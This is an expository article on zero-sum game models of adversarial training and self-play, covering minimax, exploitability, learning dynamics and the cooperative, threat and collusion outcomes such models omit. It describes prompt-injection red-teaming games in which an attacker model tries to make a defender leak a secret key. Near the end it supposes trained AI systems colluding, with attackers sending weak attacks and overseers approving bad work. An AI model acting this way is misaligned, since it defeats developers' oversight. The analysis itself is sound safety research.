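# Zero-Sum Models of Adversarial Training and Self-Play, and the Equilibria They Leave Out

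## What is a zero-sum training game, and what does its equilibrium guarantee?

In game theory, a two-player zero-sum game is one in which the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Chess and two-player poker are examples. Machine learning researchers use such games to analyse two ways of training AI systems. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. In self-play, they train an agent by having it play with or against copies or past versions of itself.

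Zero-sum games suit this purpose because their solutions are unusually simple. A player can find a strategy that guarantees a known minimum payoff against any opponent, and fairly crude learning algorithms can find such strategies through practice. Critics reply that this simplicity depends on assuming total conflict, while AI systems mostly work in settings where interests partly overlap.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

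A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Players may randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff, given the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

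Games differ in how far the players' interests agree. Zero-sum games, in which the payoffs always add up to zero, are at one extreme. (If the payoffs add up to some other constant, as in chess when a win counts 1 and a draw one half, subtracting a fixed amount from each score makes the game zero-sum without changing how anyone should play.) Common-interest games, in which all players receive the same payoff, are at the other extreme; a team of robots moving stock around one warehouse comes close. Mixed-motive games fall in between because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as they do for families who fish the same lake. "General-sum" is the wider label for any game whose payoffs need not add up to a constant. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of its online course, classes virtually all human interactions as mixed-motive, including those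 within a family or a sports team.

### Two training games

OpenAI's attack model GPT-Red is a recent and very large example of adversarial training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained the model and then used it to harden a production model, GPT-5.6, against prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page or file, hoping an AI agent will read and obey them. In each round of training, the defender is given a task, such as a web search, and the attacker is given a goal, such as making the defender post a secret key to an outside address. The attacker may alter a single tool result or a limited set of files. It tries drafts on the defender, submits a final version, and earns a reward if the attack is valid and works. The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and completing the original task.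 Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, then updates both models.

That game is adversarial but not strictly zero-sum. Wallace and colleagues call the rewards "typically asymmetric". A defender can ignore the planted instruction and still fail at the search, in which case neither side has done well. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) instead uses a zero-sum game in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. A separate judge model scores each answer from 1 (a refusal or a safe redirection) to 5 (a complete safety failure), and the two roles receive complementary rewards computed from that score. The stated aim is to stabilise training and to prevent degenerate solutions in which both sides' objectives improve together.

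One example of self-play comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game in which each player sees only part of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent by having it play itself, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players, by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It also ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder.

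The rules of Generals.io make it zero-sum, since one player's win is the other's loss. In safety training, a developer has to make the game zero-sum by choosing what to reward the attacker for.

### The minimax theorem

A single matrix A can describe a zero-sum game. Each row is an action of the first player, each column an action of the second, and each entry is the amount the first player receives, which the second player loses. If the first player uses mixed strategy p and the second uses q, the first player's expected payoff is p'Aq. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, holds for every finite matrix:

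max over p of min over q of p'Aq = min over q of max over p of p'Aq

On the left, the first player announces p and the second responds in the most damaging way. On the right, the second player announces q and the first responds. The players announce only their probabilities and keep the draw itself secret. Moving second can only help, because the second mover has more information and no fewer options, so the left side can never exceed the right. Surprisingly, the two sides are equal. Roth (2017), in *Zero Sum Games and the MinMax Theorem*, recalls that Émile Borel had proved a small special case and believed the general claim to be false. Von Neumann later said that "there could be no theory of games without that theorem".

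Both sides equal V, the value of the game. A maximin strategy, the p whose worst-case payoff is highest, earns the first player at least V on average no matter what the opponent does. The second player has a matching strategy that never concedes more than V on average. These guarantees hold even if the opponent is irrational or knows the strategy it faces. A player can compute the strategy from the payoff matrix by linear programming, without predicting the opponent's behaviour.

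Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, show that a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game exactly when each strategy is optimal in this worst-case sense. It follows that every equilibrium has the same payoff, V, and that equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. If (p, q) and (r, s) are equilibria, then so are (p, s) and (r, q), because each strategy is optimal on its own.

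In one of Karlin and Peres's examples, a submarine occupies two adjacent squares of a three-by-three grid, and a bomber who cannot see it picks one square to hit. The value of the game is a one-in-four chance of a hit, which the bomber secures by choosing at random among the four squares at the middle of each side. The submarine has several optimal strategies. It can take a random corner and the next square clockwise, or a random corner and the next square anticlockwise, and either way no square is occupied more than a quarter of the time. The bomber doesn't need to know which of these the submarine uses, and two players who learned their optimal strategies separately are still in equilibrium when they play each other.

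Equilibrium selection, the problem of which equilibrium is played when a game has several, is therefore harmless in zero-sum games. A player also neither gains nor loses by commitment, which means fixing a strategy first, where the other player can see it and respond. Roth warns that none of these properties holds in general-sum games, where players may need to coordinate on one of several equilibria and the order of moves can matter.

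### A worked example: guarding two sites

A defender can guard one of two sites, A or B. An attacker strikes one of them. If the defender is at the right site the attack fails and costs nothing. An unguarded attack costs the defender 3 at A and 1 at B, and the attacker gains what the defender loses. The defender's payoffs are:

| | Attacker strikes A | Attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender guards A** | 0 | −1 |
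| **Defender guards B** | −3 | 0 |

A defender who doesn't randomise can guarantee at best −1, by always guarding A and letting the attacker have B. An attacker who announced a fixed target in advance would get nothing, leaving the defender with 0. Mixed strategies close the gap between these two values.

Suppose the defender guards A with probability p. It then loses 3(1 − p) on average if the attacker strikes A, and p if the attacker strikes B. If these losses differ, the attacker picks the target with the larger one, so the defender should make them equal. Setting 3(1 − p) = p gives p = 3/4, and the average loss is then 3/4 for either target. If the attacker strikes A with probability q, the defender loses 1 − q on average by guarding A and 3q by guarding B. The attacker makes these equal by choosing q = 1/4, and the average loss is again 3/4. Neither side can improve by deviating alone,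 and the value of the game to the defender is −3/4.

The attacker ends up striking the less valuable site three times out of four, because the defender mostly guards the other one. The equilibrium defence also does not adapt to the attacker's actual behaviour. Against an attacker who always strikes A, it still loses 3/4 on average, although a defender who noticed the pattern could guard A every time and lose nothing. More generally, Freund and Schapire (1996) point out in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* that a real opponent may not be truly adversarial, and a player who insists on the worst-case strategy then gives up gains it could have made.

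### Exploitability

A strategy's exploitability is how far it falls short of the guarantee, measured as the amount a best-responding opponent can gain against it beyond the value of the game. Guarding A with probability 3/4 has an exploitability of zero. A defender who always guards A loses 1 to an attacker who strikes B, which is 1/4 more than the value of the game, so the exploitability is 1/4. Choosing between the sites with a fair coin is worse, because the defender loses 3/2 on average to a strike on A, for an exploitability of 3/4. Always guarding B has an exploitability of 9/4.

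Researchers often apply the term "exploitability" to all the players' strategies together. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *Finding Nash equilibria by minimizing approximate exploitability with learned best responses*, add up what each player could gain by deviating alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, this total, also called the duality gap, equals the sum of the two sides' separate exploitabilities and is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. If the defender always guards A and the attacker chooses its target with a fair coin, each has an exploitability of 1/4, and the gap is 1/2.

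Computing the measure exactly requires a true best response, which is hard to find in a large game. A low estimate can therefore mean that a strategy is sound, or only that the search for a counter-strategy was weak.

### Why practice leads to equilibrium, on average

Linear programming needs the whole payoff matrix, which may be unknown or far too large to write down. Freund and Schapire instead studied a player who learns from repeated play. They measured success by regret, the difference between what the player earned over many rounds and what the best fixed strategy would have earned against the same sequence of opposing moves. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero, whatever the opponent does.

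One simple algorithm of this kind is Freund and Schapire's, in which the player starts with equal weights on all actions. After each round, the player multiplies each action's weight by a factor that is smaller the more that action would have lost, then plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. With n actions and losses between 0 and 1, the average regret after T rounds is at most √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.012.

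Now let both players learn this way. After T rounds, call the average of the first player's strategies p̄ and the average of the second player's q̄. The first player's average regret is the best payoff available against q̄, minus the average payoff it actually received. The second player's average regret is the average payoff it actually conceded, minus the least it could have conceded against p̄. The amount received and the amount conceded are the same number, because the game is zero-sum, so they cancel when the two regrets are added. What remains is

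(best payoff available against q̄) − (worst payoff that p̄ can suffer)

and this is the duality gap of the two average strategies. Farina (2024), in *Learning in games*, gives the argument in a few lines. If both average regrets go to zero, so does the gap, and the averages approach equilibrium. In the guarding game, where losses run up to 3, the bound puts the gap at no more than about 0.07 after 10,000 rounds.

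The same reasoning proves the minimax theorem. Suppose that moving second in some game were worth a fixed amount more than moving first. Let one player use a no-regret algorithm while the other best-responds to it every round. The best-responder effectively moves second, so on average it gets at least the second mover's payoff. But the learner does nearly as well as if it had known its opponent's average play in advance, so the best-responder can get at most the first mover's payoff plus the learner's average regret. That regret goes to zero, so after enough rounds it is smaller than the supposed advantage, and the two bounds contradict each other.

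The argument does not extend to general-sum games, where one player's gain need not equal the other's loss and so the payoffs do not cancel. In these games, no-regret learning leads only to a looser condition, the coarse correlated equilibrium. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) cites a result of Viossat and Zapechelnyuk that such an equilibrium can consist entirely of strategies that are worse than some alternative no matter what the opponent does.

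### Why the latest strategy may never settle

The convergence result concerns averages over the whole history of play. The learners' current strategies can behave differently, as the guarding game shows. Suppose the defender mostly guards A. Strikes on B pay better, so the attacker drifts toward B. Once the attacker strikes A less than a quarter of the time, the defender does better at B and starts to move there. When the defender guards A less than three quarters of the time, A becomes the better target and the attacker returns to it. The defender then follows, and the cycle repeats.

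Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that this circling is typical of a broad family of no-regret methods in continuous time. In these methods, each player favours the strategy that maximises total payoff so far minus a penalty for concentrating on a few actions. If the game has an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, as the guarding game does, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) credits Bailey and Piliouras with discovering that in discrete time, players who update weights by multiplication drift away from such an equilibrium, toward the edge of the strategy space. The paper extends the finding of persistent oscillation to a wide class of no-regret algorithms in which players see only each other's actions, not the probabilities behind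 them.

A developer who stops training and ships the most recent strategy could therefore ship a poor one. In the guarding game, that strategy might nearly always guard B, with exploitability close to 9/4, even though the average strategy over the whole run is almost perfect.

Newer algorithms remove the problem in some cases. In *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) study regret matching, in which a player chooses actions in proportion to how much it regrets not having used them. Libratus, the program that reached superhuman play in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, used methods of this type. For one variant, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the average strategies, the best pair of strategies reached during training, and the latest pair all approach equilibrium when the players update in turn. They also construct a game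 in which this variant, started from the same point, converges if the players take turns but never does if they update at the same time.

These proofs cover games that fit in a finite payoff matrix, but even in those games, people use methods that have not been proven to converge in general. Nguyen and colleagues note that Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, uses a close relative of their method as its equilibrium solver, and that nobody has a general convergence guarantee for that solver. Agents built on neural networks are even further from what the proofs cover. Straka and colleagues found that their Generals.io agent played consistently better when they deployed a running average of the network's parameters instead of the latest ones. This resembles the theorem about averages, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply because averaging a network's parameters is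 different from averaging its strategies. The evidence that such agents are strong comes from matches, which only show how an agent did against the opponents it played.

### Two separate complaints

Objections to zero-sum training come in two forms, and people often run them together.

The training game may have the wrong payoffs, and the consequences depend on whose payoffs are wrong. Suppose a break-in at B really costs the defender 5, but the developers wrote down 1. A defender trained to guard A three quarters of the time then loses 3.75 on average to an attacker who strikes B. The guarantee is still mathematically correct, but it limits the loss under the payoffs the developers wrote down, not the real loss. Suppose instead that the defender's costs are right but the attacker's payoffs are wrong, because the attacker actually prefers what is at B. The defender's floor of −3/4 still holds,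 since it applies against every possible attacker, but the developers can no longer be sure that the defender could not have done better.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue against zero-sum payoffs in the safety training of language models because attackers and defenders have distinct aims that are not perfectly opposed. They say that rewarding the attacker for everything the defender does badly leads it to seek the wrong failures. An attacker can then succeed simply by getting the defender to produce gibberish.

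The other complaint is that the deployed agent will face a different game. A new opponent alone does not change the game, so if the rules and payoffs stay the same and training got close to equilibrium, the minimax guarantee covers strangers as well as copies of the agent. The game does change when the agent meets someone whose interests partly match its own, and the equilibrium strategy can then do badly. For example, two defenders from the guarding game working together could cover both sites and lose nothing. But if each independently randomises according to its equilibrium strategy, both will be at A nine times out of sixteen, leaving B unguarded, and testing either defender in the original game would not reveal the problem.

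DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a general difficulty, since an algorithm that does well with copies of itself must also cope with other agents, and few methods have guarantees for both. If, as the Cooperative AI Foundation holds, most real-world interactions are mixed-motive, then agents from zero-sum training will often end up in games they never practised.

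Either complaint can hold without the other. The Generals.io agent trained on exactly the payoffs of the game it later played, but its victories are no evidence of how it would treat an ally. A language model might meet in deployment just the kind of attacker it trained against and still be unsafe, because the judge in training scored the wrong thing. Developers can address the first complaint by changing what they reward. To address the second, they need to change whom the agent trains with and test it in cross-play, with partners or opponents from separate training runs.

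## Which outcomes does a zero-sum model rule out?

In a two-player zero-sum game, no outcome is better for both players than another. If changing the outcome raises one player's payoff by 2, it lowers the other's by 2. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when nobody can gain without somebody else losing, so every outcome of a zero-sum game is Pareto-efficient. The model therefore cannot represent several common problems, however badly the players play, or most kinds of cooperation.

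The games below are all general-sum unless the text says otherwise. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

### Losses for both sides

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
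| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other player does. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. A zero-sum game cannot contain both outcomes, because its payoffs always add up to the same total, and here they add up to 6 when both players cooperate and 2 when both defect.

A developer who rewards agents for beating each other can miss the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If each agent's reward is its own score minus its opponent's, the game becomes zero-sum, and both outcomes give each agent a reward of 0. Defection is still the best choice, but the rewards no longer reflect the 4 points that the two agents together lose when both defect instead of cooperating.

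Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe a game, known as the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two AI agents want almost the same thing and still reach the worst result. Each agent supplies part of a service and picks a quality level from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level or 2 if they tied. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10 and leaves its partner with 6. The partner can then do better by dropping to 5, and so on until both choose 0, where each gets 2 and the service is worthless. This is the only equilibrium. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, typical learning algorithms that use only the agent's own payoff, such as Q-learning with random exploration, would end up there. Adding more quality levels can bring the agents' goals arbitrarily close to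 the users' goal of high quality without changing the result.

### Equilibria of unequal worth

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Both prefer the stag outcome, but a hunter gains by hunting stag only if the other is more than 75% likely to do the same. Two cautious hunters can keep hunting hare indefinitely, and neither can reach the better outcome by switching alone.

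A zero-sum model rules out equilibria with different payoffs, and it rules out players doing worse because they chose strategies from different equilibria. In a two-player zero-sum game, each equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Every equilibrium therefore gives a player the same payoff, and players can combine strategies from different equilibria without loss. Neither is true in the stag hunt, where hunting the stag together gives each hunter 4, both hunting hares gives each 3, and a hunter who goes after the stag while the other goes after a hare gets nothing.

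### Threats

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In each of the two pure-strategy equilibria, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. The row player can get its preferred equilibrium by convincing the column player that it will go straight no matter what, for instance by throwing its steering wheel out of the window. If both drivers do this at once, they crash. In a third equilibrium, each driver goes straight one time in ten, so they crash once in a hundred games.

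The threat works because a crash would hurt the column player. The row player has to commit to it because a crash would also hurt the row player, who would otherwise back down. In a zero-sum game, whatever hurts the target benefits the threatener by the same amount. The threatener would carry out the harmful action anyway if it could, and the target's maximin strategy already accounts for that. No threat can push a player who uses that strategy below the value of the game.

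Extortion also relies on promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that ransomware works better when the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. The victim pays because both sides prefer payment and recovery to no payment and no recovery. In a zero-sum game, two players can never both prefer one outcome to another.

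### Commitment

Commitment can also help a player without any threat of mutual harm:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The row player gets 1 more from U than from D in either column, so it always chooses U when both players move at the same time. The column player's best response to U is L, so the only equilibrium is (U, L), where the row player gets a payoff of 2.

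Now suppose the row player commits to D where the column player can see it. The column player's best response is R, and the row player gets 3. The row player gains 1 by committing to an action it would never choose freely. The column player gets 1 with or without the commitment.

The row player can do better still by committing to randomise. If it plays U with probability u, the column player expects u from L and 1 − u from R, so it is willing to choose R as long as u is at most one half. The row player then earns 3 + u on average, which reaches 3.5 at u = 1/2 if the column player breaks the tie by choosing R. Setting u slightly below one half earns almost as much without relying on the tie. This time the gain comes partly from the column player, whose expected payoff falls to 1/2. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows more generally that a leader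 who can commit to mixed strategies before a follower chooses a best reply does at least as well as in the equilibria of the simultaneous game.

To see what happens when interests are opposed, keep the row player's payoffs and make the column player's payoffs their exact negatives:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, −2 | 4, −4 |
| **D** | 1, −1 | 3, −3 |

The column player now prefers L whatever the row player does. Committing to D gives the row player 1, less than the 2 it gets from U.

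The minimax theorem extends this to every finite zero-sum game. If the follower picks the reply that hurts the leader most, the leader's best commitment secures only the value of the game, which the leader already gets in equilibrium. In the original game, commitment helped the row player because the column player's best reply to D was also good for the row player.

### Harmful options and harmful information

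The commitment game also shows that an extra option can hurt the player who has it. If the row player has only D, the column player answers with R and the row player gets 3. If the row player also has U, which gives it a higher payoff than D against either reply, the column player expects U and switches to L, so the row player gets only 2. Removing U would help the row player only if the column player knew that U was gone.

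In a zero-sum game, giving a player an additional option cannot lower the value of the game to that player. The player can still use every old strategy, and each one guarantees the same minimum payoff as before against any opponent, including one who expects the player to use the new option.

Players in general-sum games sometimes have reason to give up options together. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss disarmament, in which players take turns removing actions from the game, and each checks that the other has done its part before continuing. In nuclear arms reduction, for example, neither side wants to scrap most of its warheads before the other has started. Disarmament doesn't always lead to a good outcome, and determining whether it can is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

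Gaining information can hurt a player in the same way. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) uses the example of two firms that make the same product at the same cost. If they choose their output at the same time, they earn equal profits. If one firm can observe the other's output before choosing its own, the firm that chooses first produces more and the observer has to produce less. With a price of 12 minus total output and no production costs, for example, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16 when they choose at the same time. When one observes the other, the firm that chooses first makes 6 units and earns 18, while the observer makes 3 and earns 9.

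The follower loses because the leader knows the follower will see its choice. Likewise, in Chicken, a driver who knows the other is watching can go straight and expect the other to swerve. If the follower could look without the leader's knowledge, looking could only help.

Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*, explain that in a zero-sum game, giving extra information to only one player cannot lower that player's equilibrium payoff. The player can ignore the information and still guarantee the same payoff as before, even if the opponent knows that the player has it.

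Information that both players receive can still harm one of them in a zero-sum game, because the opponent learns it too. In one of Lehrer and Rosenberg's examples, chance picks one of two zero-sum games. In game 1, the row player earns 1 only if both players choose their first action. In game 2, it earns 1 whenever the two choices match. If the games are equally likely and neither player knows which one it is, the value to the row player is 1/3. If only the row player finds out, the value rises to 1/2. If both find out, it falls to 1/4, because the column player can hold the row player to 0 in game 1 and to 1/2 in game 2.

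### Cooperation and collusion through repetition

Players who meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player using the "grim trigger" strategy cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Suppose a payoff in the next round counts for a fraction γ of the same payoff now. Against a grim-trigger player, permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting immediately is worth 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + γ/(1 − γ). With these payoffs, cooperation is at least as good when γ is 1/3 or more, so two players this patient who both use grim trigger are in equilibrium, and they cooperate in every round.

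The folk theorem is a family of results about repeated games. If the players are patient enough, almost any average payoffs that the game can produce are possible in equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the others could force it down to. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. Mutual cooperation is possible, but so is an arrangement in which the row player always cooperates and averages 1.5, while the column player alternates between cooperating and defecting and averages 3.5. The row player accepts this because refusing would lead to permanent defection and a payoff of 1.

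Conitzer and Oesterheld see this abundance of equilibria as a reason not to rely on repetition, because players still have to settle on one. They also cite work by Moon and Conitzer on players connected in a social network, where news of a defection spreads and others retaliate. In Moon and Conitzer's experiments, a small change in conditions could shrink the largest group able to sustain cooperation from everyone to no one.

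Repeating a two-player zero-sum game adds no new equilibrium payoffs. In every round, the row player can guarantee itself an average of V, the value of the game, and the column player can hold it to at most V. Every equilibrium of the repeated game therefore gives the row player an average of exactly V. A grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation here, because the players have no joint gain to lose.

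Repetition can support collusion the same way it supports cooperation. If "cooperate" means charging a high price and "defect" means undercutting a competitor, two sellers can keep prices high by threatening a price war. Both sellers can gain because the customers, who pay the higher prices, are not players in the game. If the model included the customers as a third player, the three payoffs could sum to zero and the sellers could still collude. Ruling out collusion therefore requires both zero-sum payoffs and only two players.

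Software agents may not need repetition to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each side submits a program that can read the other side's code. A program could cooperate if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If both sides submit this program, both cooperate, and if one side switches to a different program, the other defects. However, a single differing line of code is enough to break this cooperation. A more robust program cooperates with a small fixed probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. In a zero-sum game, reading the opponent's code might help a player win, but it could not make both sides better off.

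### When a learner does better away from equilibrium

The commitment game has a close counterpart in adversarial training. A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, models a learner that chooses a hypothesis w, such as the settings of a classifier. An adversary responds with f(w), a probability distribution that favours examples on which w does badly. The learner's objective is a low average loss, a measure of error.

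The post looks for a hypothesis that needs no further change once the adversary has responded to it. Let h(w) be the set of hypotheses with the lowest average loss on f(w), the examples selected against w. A fixed point is a hypothesis w* that belongs to h(w*), so that retraining on the examples selected against w* gives the learner no reason to move. The proof that a fixed point exists uses Kakutani's theorem, which requires three things:

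- The set of possible hypotheses must be non-empty, convex and compact (closed and bounded, in the usual cases). The post assumes this.
- Each set h(w) must be non-empty and convex. Convexity follows from a further assumption, that the loss is a convex function of the hypothesis.
- The sets h(w) must not jump to distant hypotheses when w changes slightly. This holds because the adversary's response and the loss vary continuously.

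Convexity is a strong assumption, and the loss of a deep neural network is generally not convex in its parameters. The theorem also gives no efficient way to find the fixed point. Where the theorem applies, the fixed point corresponds to a Nash equilibrium between the learner and an adversary that maximises its own objective.

The post adds that the learner may get a lower loss away from the fixed point, because the adversary might respond to a different hypothesis with easier examples. The commitment table shows this if the row player is the learner, with a loss of 4 minus its payoff, and the column player is an adversary with the original, not fully opposed payoffs. At the equilibrium (U, L), the learner's loss is 2. If the learner adopts D and stays there, the adversary switches to R and the loss falls to 1. A learner that always adjusts to the current examples would miss this, because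 it would respond to R by going back to U.

If the adversary's objective is exactly the learner's loss, the learner cannot do better than its equilibrium hypothesis by choosing another one and letting the adversary respond. Let w* and the distribution d* be an equilibrium of this zero-sum game, and let w be any other hypothesis. The adversary maximises loss, so its response to w causes at least as much loss as d* would. And d* causes at least as much loss for w as for w*, because w* is the learner's best response to d*. So w does no better than w*. With a different objective, the adversary may respond to w with a distribution that causes less loss than d* would, so the first inequality may not hold.

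The lower loss does not necessarily make the system safer. In the example, D has a loss of 1 against this adversary but could have a loss of 3 against another, while U never has a loss above 2. A developer who judged the learner only by its errors on the adversary's examples would prefer D, even though it is less robust. D might be the right choice if the adversary is a good model of the opponent the system will actually meet, but the developer should care about the worst case if the adversary stands in for all possible attackers.

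### Which of these outcomes matter for safety?

These outcomes can still occur when a model leaves them out. If a developer takes only the row player's payoffs from the tables above and assumes that the column player wants the opposite, the maximin strategies are to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, hunt hare in the stag hunt and swerve in chicken, each with an exploitability of zero. No opponent can push these agents' payoffs below 1, 3 and −1, respectively. But two such agents would defect on each other in the prisoner's dilemma and both hunt hare in the stag hunt, and in chicken either one would swerve for any driver who threatened to go straight. Exploitability is calculated from one player's payoffs, so it doesn't measure whether both players missed a better outcome.

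Hammond and colleagues classify failures among AI agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' goals agree. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict, which they define broadly, is any outcome in a mixed-motive game that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. Hammond and colleagues leave out constant-sum games in which cooperation would be desirable, because no agent in such a game can gain unless another loses.

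Miscoordination is perhaps the least worrying of the three in the long run. The agents have no reason to deceive each other, so better communication and reasoning should help. It can still be dangerous when there is no time to talk. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model to follow the US convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another to follow the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experimenters built in the clash on purpose, so the result is weak evidence of how often such clashes would arise in practice. But it shows that two agents can each follow a good convention and still fail as a pair, like hunters who expect different equilibria.

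Conflict covers the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, and greater capability may make it worse. A more capable agent is better at pursuing its own side's advantage, including by making threats believable. Hammond and colleagues give the Soviet Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", as an extreme example of dangerous commitment. The Soviet Union built it to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if an attack incapacitated its leaders. Once the system had triggered, people would have had little chance to stop the launch, which made the threat credible but also made a false alarm dangerous. States or companies that want credible threats could have a similar motive to hand decisions to AI agents and make it hard for humans to intervene.

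Aligning each agent with its own user does not solve this problem, because the users' interests may conflict. Banning every kind of commitment would not help either, because agents also need commitments to make believable promises and keep agreements. A zero-sum analysis of two agents would leave out these promises and agreements along with the threats.

Collusion also matters because some safety methods depend on AI systems not cooperating. Hammond and colleagues list adversarial training among these methods, along with schemes in which one AI system oversees another. An attacker and a defender in training might both get higher rewards if the attacker submitted only weak attacks, or an overseer might approve work that it should reject. The developer would lose, but a two-player model leaves out the developer's payoff. Eric Drexler has argued that developers can avoid such collusion fairly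 easily by restricting how the systems communicate and by giving them different training data and objectives. Hammond and colleagues reply that hardly anyone had tested how well the safety schemes hold up against collusion. A proof that assumes zero-sum payoffs cannot settle this disagreement, because under that assumption the two systems have nothing to gain by working together.

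## When is a zero-sum game a sound model of a learning problem?

A two-player zero-sum game fully fits a learning problem when four conditions hold:

- The problem has only two players.
- Their payoffs are opposed, or rescaling makes them so.
- Training can get close to an equilibrium.
- The trained agent faces the same payoffs in use as it did in training.

A chess program playing to win comes close to meeting all four conditions. Many other problems meet only some of them. A zero-sum model can still be useful for those problems, but the guarantees it loses depend on which condition fails.

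### What counts as opposed

In a strictly competitive game, the two players rank outcomes in opposite order, but their payoffs need not add up to zero. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, prove that a game is strictly competitive exactly when one player's payoff is a constant minus a positive multiple of the other's. Rescaling and shifting one player's payoffs then makes the game zero-sum without changing how either player should play. Game theorists had relied on this result since the 1950s, but according to Khan and colleagues, the first proof for games with finitely many actions came only in 2009.

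In a zero-sum game, the players must rank gambles, as well as sure outcomes, in opposite orders. Two chess players rank the possible results of their game in opposite orders. But if each values a win at 1, a draw at 0.7 and a loss at 0, both prefer a certain draw to a coin flip between winning and losing, which is worth 0.5 to each. Two evenly matched players would then gain by agreeing to a draw before they start. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0, chess is strictly competitive only if the two players' values for a draw add up to 1, as they do under the usual scoring of one half each.

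In a strictly competitive game, the worst-case guarantee carries over in the new units, and the results on learning carry over too. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) shows that standard learning methods, with suitable learning rates, behave in these games as they do in a "hidden" zero-sum game.

### Same incentives, different stakes

Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, study a looser relation called strategic equivalence. Two games are strategically equivalent if switching from one action to another changes a player's payoff by the same amount in both games, whatever the others do. Adding an amount that depends only on the other players' actions to a player's payoff therefore gives a strategically equivalent game, with the same best responses and Nash equilibria.

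The prisoner's dilemma in the previous section, where a lone defector gets 4, is equivalent to a zero-sum game in this sense. Each player gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 for defecting. We can subtract 3 from a player's payoff when the other cooperates and 1 when the other defects, since the player controls neither amount. A lone defector then gets 1, a lone cooperator gets −1, and both get 0 if they choose the same action. The new game is zero-sum, and defecting still gives a player exactly 1 more than cooperating. But mutual cooperation and mutual defection now give each player the same payoff, whereas in the original game they gave 3 and 1.

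The worst-case guarantee can disappear too. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; the row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. In equilibrium, both choose at random with equal odds, and the value is 0. If the row player also receives 10 whenever the column player shows heads, neither player's incentives change, so both still randomise in equilibrium, and the row player averages 5. But if the column player always shows tails, the randomising row player averages 0, when always showing tails would have guaranteed at least 1. Strategic equivalence lets a developer use zero-sum methods to find an equilibrium, but playing the equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees the equilibrium payoff.

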